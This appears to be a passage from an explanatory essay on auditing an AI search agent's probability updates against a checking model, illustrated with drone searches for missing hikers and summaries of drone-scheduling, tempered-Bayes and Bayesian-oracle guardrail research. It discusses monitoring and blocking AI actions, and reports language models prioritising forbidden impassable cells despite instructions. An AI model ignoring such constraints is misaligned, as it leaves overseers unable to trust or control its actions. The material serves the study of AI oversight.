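A planner can find out which situation applies by scoring both the posteriors an agent stated in past searches and the posteriors calculated from its stated priors and likelihoods. If the stated posteriors score better, the planner should distrust the agent's explicit numbers. If the calculated posteriors score better, the agent should let a program do its updating.

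*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that whether Bayes' rule conserves all the information depends on how one measures information. If beliefs are expressed as degrees of possibility, which needn't add up to 1, a different rule conserves it. A large gap shows that an agent departed from the ordinary rule, but showing that the departure did harm requires scoring the agent's beliefs against real outcomes.

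### Five missing hikers

In a simulation, Yinghao Zhang and colleagues compared a language model with Bayesian search, and the Bayesian search did much worse. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* describes a search for five people in a wilderness seven kilometres square. They left the southern trailhead at 8:30 for an overlook in the northeast: a parent with a seven-year-old, a couple in their thirties and an experienced hiker aged 22. Another walker last saw them at a fork in the trail at 10:00. Unknown to the searchers, the group then split up. The parent and child headed for a pond, the couple for a campsite and the young hiker for the overlook. Ten drones set out from the trailhead at 11:00.

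In each search cycle, the language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasons in writing about where each person could have got to and then ranks the cells. An optimiser removes the cells the drones can't search and assigns the drones so that the longest flight is as short as possible. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Victims found (of 5) | Runs that found everyone | Search cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
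| Bayesian search, uniform prior | 0 | 0 of 5 | 33 |
| Fixed clue-based map, nearby cells favoured | 2.8 | 0 of 5 | 31 |
| Bayesian search, clue-based prior | 3.0 | 0 of 5 | 28 |
| Language model and optimiser | 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 3.8 |

In one run, the first flight found the parent and child near the fork. The language model then shifted its priorities east towards the campsite, where the drones found the couple, and finally to the overlook route. The search took under 15 minutes from launch.

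An auditor who used the uniform map as a checking model would have marked this agent as far too confident. But the map was misspecified because it contained nothing about the pond, the child's walking speed or the overlook, and the agent was right to depart from it.

We can learn less from the experiment about Bayesian search in general, because the baselines look weak. The uniform version made 33 rounds of flights and found nobody in any run. Sending all ten drones to random cells each round would have given it a better than even chance of finding at least one of the three groups in a run. Instead, it chose cells by their expected return per second of travel and searching, which favours cells near the trailhead, and the hikers had walked away from there. The poor results may be due to that rule as much as to the prior.

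Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of a fixed prior when people keep moving and new observations arrive. That fits the fixed map in the table, but the clue-based Bayesian search did update for movement and empty cells, and it still found only three people. The comparison lacks a Bayesian search that starts from the language model's own first map. If that search also found everyone, the language model's advantage would lie in reading the clues; otherwise, the model would seem to be better at updating as well.

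The five runs are also little more than one case, because they share the same map, clue text and three destinations. The random seed changes the direction in which people wander after they arrive. Even if the runs were independent, a method that succeeds only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The language model also received walking speeds for children, adults and experienced hikers that covered the speeds in the simulation, and a hint that lost people seek water. The clue-based prior used the water hint too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but real hikers may behave less like the reference material than the simulated ones do.

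The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. Qwen3 Max and Qwen Plus also found everyone in every run, while Qwen Flash found 1.6 people on average, fewer than the clue-based Bayesian search. When the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro skip the written reasoning about movement, it found 3.2 people on average and completed one run in five. When it assigned the drones directly, it found 4.0 and completed two runs. With drones assigned to the selected cells at random, the search still found everyone, less than a minute later on average, so the optimiser's matching wasn't the reason for the success.

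The checking model was more useful for filtering out impassable cells. In 26% of its responses, about five out of 19, the successful language model gave priority to at least one such cell, although its instructions were to give them zero. Qwen Plus did so in 50% of its responses, and still completed every run because the filter discarded those cells. Catching this error takes only a map that marks cliffs and deep water, so the checking model can do it very well even when it predicts poorly where people went.

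### Repairs and their limits

The easiest precaution is a predictive check. Before each search, the planner records the search model's probability of success, and later compares these forecasts with the results. If twenty independent searches each had a calculated probability of success of 0.6 and only six found anyone, the search model is probably wrong, because a correct one would produce six or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

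A model can also pass such a check when two errors cancel. Suppose one model gives the trail a probability of area of 0.40 and a probability of detection of 0.8, while another gives it 0.64 and 0.5. Both give a sweep of the trail a 0.32 chance of success, so counting successes can't distinguish them. But after an empty sweep, the trail's probability of area falls to 0.118 in the first model and 0.47 in the second. Separate trials of the drones' detection rate could distinguish the two models.

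#### Tempering the evidence

Another repair is to make the model learn more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, raise each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the evidence has no effect. If the planner uses η = 0.5 for the hat, the probability of the shore rises from 0.368 to 0.57 instead of 0.746. For an empty trail sweep, using η = 0.5 is equivalent to lowering the probability of detection from 0.8 to 0.55.

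Their experiments show why this can be worth doing. They generated data in which four variables out of 50 affected an outcome, and used Bayesian methods to work out which variables mattered. The model assumed that all the data were equally noisy. In the misspecified version, half the data points had no noise at all and lay exactly where the best prediction would put them. Standard Bayesian updating then favoured models with far too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors, even though the added points look harmless. When the assumption about noise was correct, standard updating performed very well.

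This result is worse than settling on the best available hypothesis. That hypothesis was on the list with a reasonable prior, but the posterior moved away from it and recovered only with very large samples. Recovery took even longer with 100 variables to choose from. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the theorems that guarantee convergence to the nearest hypothesis need much stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is right.

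To choose η, they replay the data in order with a range of values. At each step, they measure how badly each hypothesis predicts the next data point and weight that loss by the hypothesis's current posterior. They then pick the η with the lowest total loss. They score the hypotheses individually because a blend of bad hypotheses can predict well, which hides the problem. When they chose η by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, it stayed close to 1. Their method did nearly as well as standard updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong.

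They call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. In a search, a dozen clues and sweeps are too few to learn η from. A planner could estimate η from past searches, but only if the model's errors in those searches resemble its errors in the current one. Tempering weakens good evidence along with bad. If the problem is an overrated sweep, correcting the 0.8 is better than discounting the hat as well. Changing η also can't add a possibility that the map leaves out, such as the hiker being in a car.

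Tempering the checking model also changes the audit, because with η = 0.5 an agent that updates perfectly will appear to move its beliefs twice as far as it should. So the planner needs to keep an untempered version for judging the agent's arithmetic.

#### Running rival models

A planner can also build several checking models with different assumptions. For the hiker, one could use the original numbers, another the corrected scenario weights, and a third a trail sweep that detects only half the time. After the sweep and the hat, these models assign the shore probabilities of 0.746, 0.686 and 0.667. An agent that assigns 0.97 is far from all three, which strengthens the case that it overreacted. An agent that assigns 0.70 falls within their range, and a planner with only one model might have wasted time investigating the difference.

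The evidence barely distinguishes between these rival models. The empty sweep followed by the hat had a probability of about 0.10 under each of the first two and 0.11 under the third. The models also share every assumption that nobody thought to vary, including the likelihoods for the hat. Two models from people who haven't spoken to each other are a better check than three from one planner, but even those two may rely on the same language-model judgment of whether a clue is relevant.

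#### Listening to the most worried theory

When the models disagree, averaging them can hide a serious risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where one of several theories is correct but we don't know which. A majority vote fails if the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory is always safe, but it gives an implausible theory as much influence as a well-supported one. As a compromise, the paper proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible, and blocking an action if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

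One version of their rule goes down the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. Suppose the harm is abandoning the trail while the hiker is still there, and four theories have these probabilities:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the theory | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
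| Chance he is on the trail | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The average chance that he is on the trail is about 8%. With α = 0.1, the rule keeps the first two theories and also gives 8%. With α = 0.05, it keeps three and gives 25%, and with α = 0.02, it keeps all four and gives 60%, so the choice of α can determine whether the drones are allowed to leave.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never discards the true theory and the true risk never exceeds the rule's estimate. This holds even when the observations depend on one another, but the condition on α is strict. For 95% assurance about a theory with a prior of 0.05, α must be below 0.0025, so the planner must consider theories with a posterior of only 0.25%.

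They tried the rule on a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward set off an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a very small α blocked almost every action, which prevented both deaths and rewards. A value near 1 allowed frequent deaths. For values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment doesn't give a strong reason to prefer the rule to the average.

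The game also left out this problem, because the true theory was always on the list. The guarantee holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories as one way to relax this requirement, and list it as an open problem. A reserve hypothesis such as "something else is going on" doesn't meet the requirement by itself, because it gives no estimate of the harm from leaving the trail.

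Their paper also describes an error that no amount of data will reveal. A theory about whether harm occurred and a theory about whether a sensor recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so the evidence can't favour one over the other. In the hiker search, the drones' logs alone can't distinguish "nobody is on the trail" from "the software reports nobody on the trail".

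### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Language models now forecast well enough that it is hard to justify blaming the agent by default for an unexplained gap, as was reasonable when they were poor forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records.

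These contests score forecasts of public events, not how far a probability moves after one clue, such as a red hat. They also concern the best systems, and Qwen Flash's results show how much worse a weaker agent can be. Still, the checking model's judgments come from a planner who is probably not a champion forecaster, so there is no general reason to trust the planner's guess about how much a hat should change the probability more than a strong agent's.

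How to interpret a disagreement between the agent and the checking model depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 5% of its updates and the checking model in 20%, independently. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the checking model 83% of the time. If each is wrong 10% of the time, either is equally likely to be the one at fault. A team that upgrades its agent but keeps its old map may therefore find that a growing share of its alerts come from errors in the map.

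Whether to trust the agent or the checking model also depends on which number is in dispute. If the agent sends a drone to search a cliff face that the map correctly marks as impassable, or fails to lower the trail's probability after a sweep with a measured detection rate, the planner should presume that the checking model is right. If they disagree about scenario weights or how to interpret a clue such as a hat, the planner should treat the agent as a second forecaster and prefer whichever has the better record on similar cases. If the agent raises a possibility that the map leaves out, such as the hiker getting a lift home, its record hardly matters, because the planner can check by telephoning the hiker's house.
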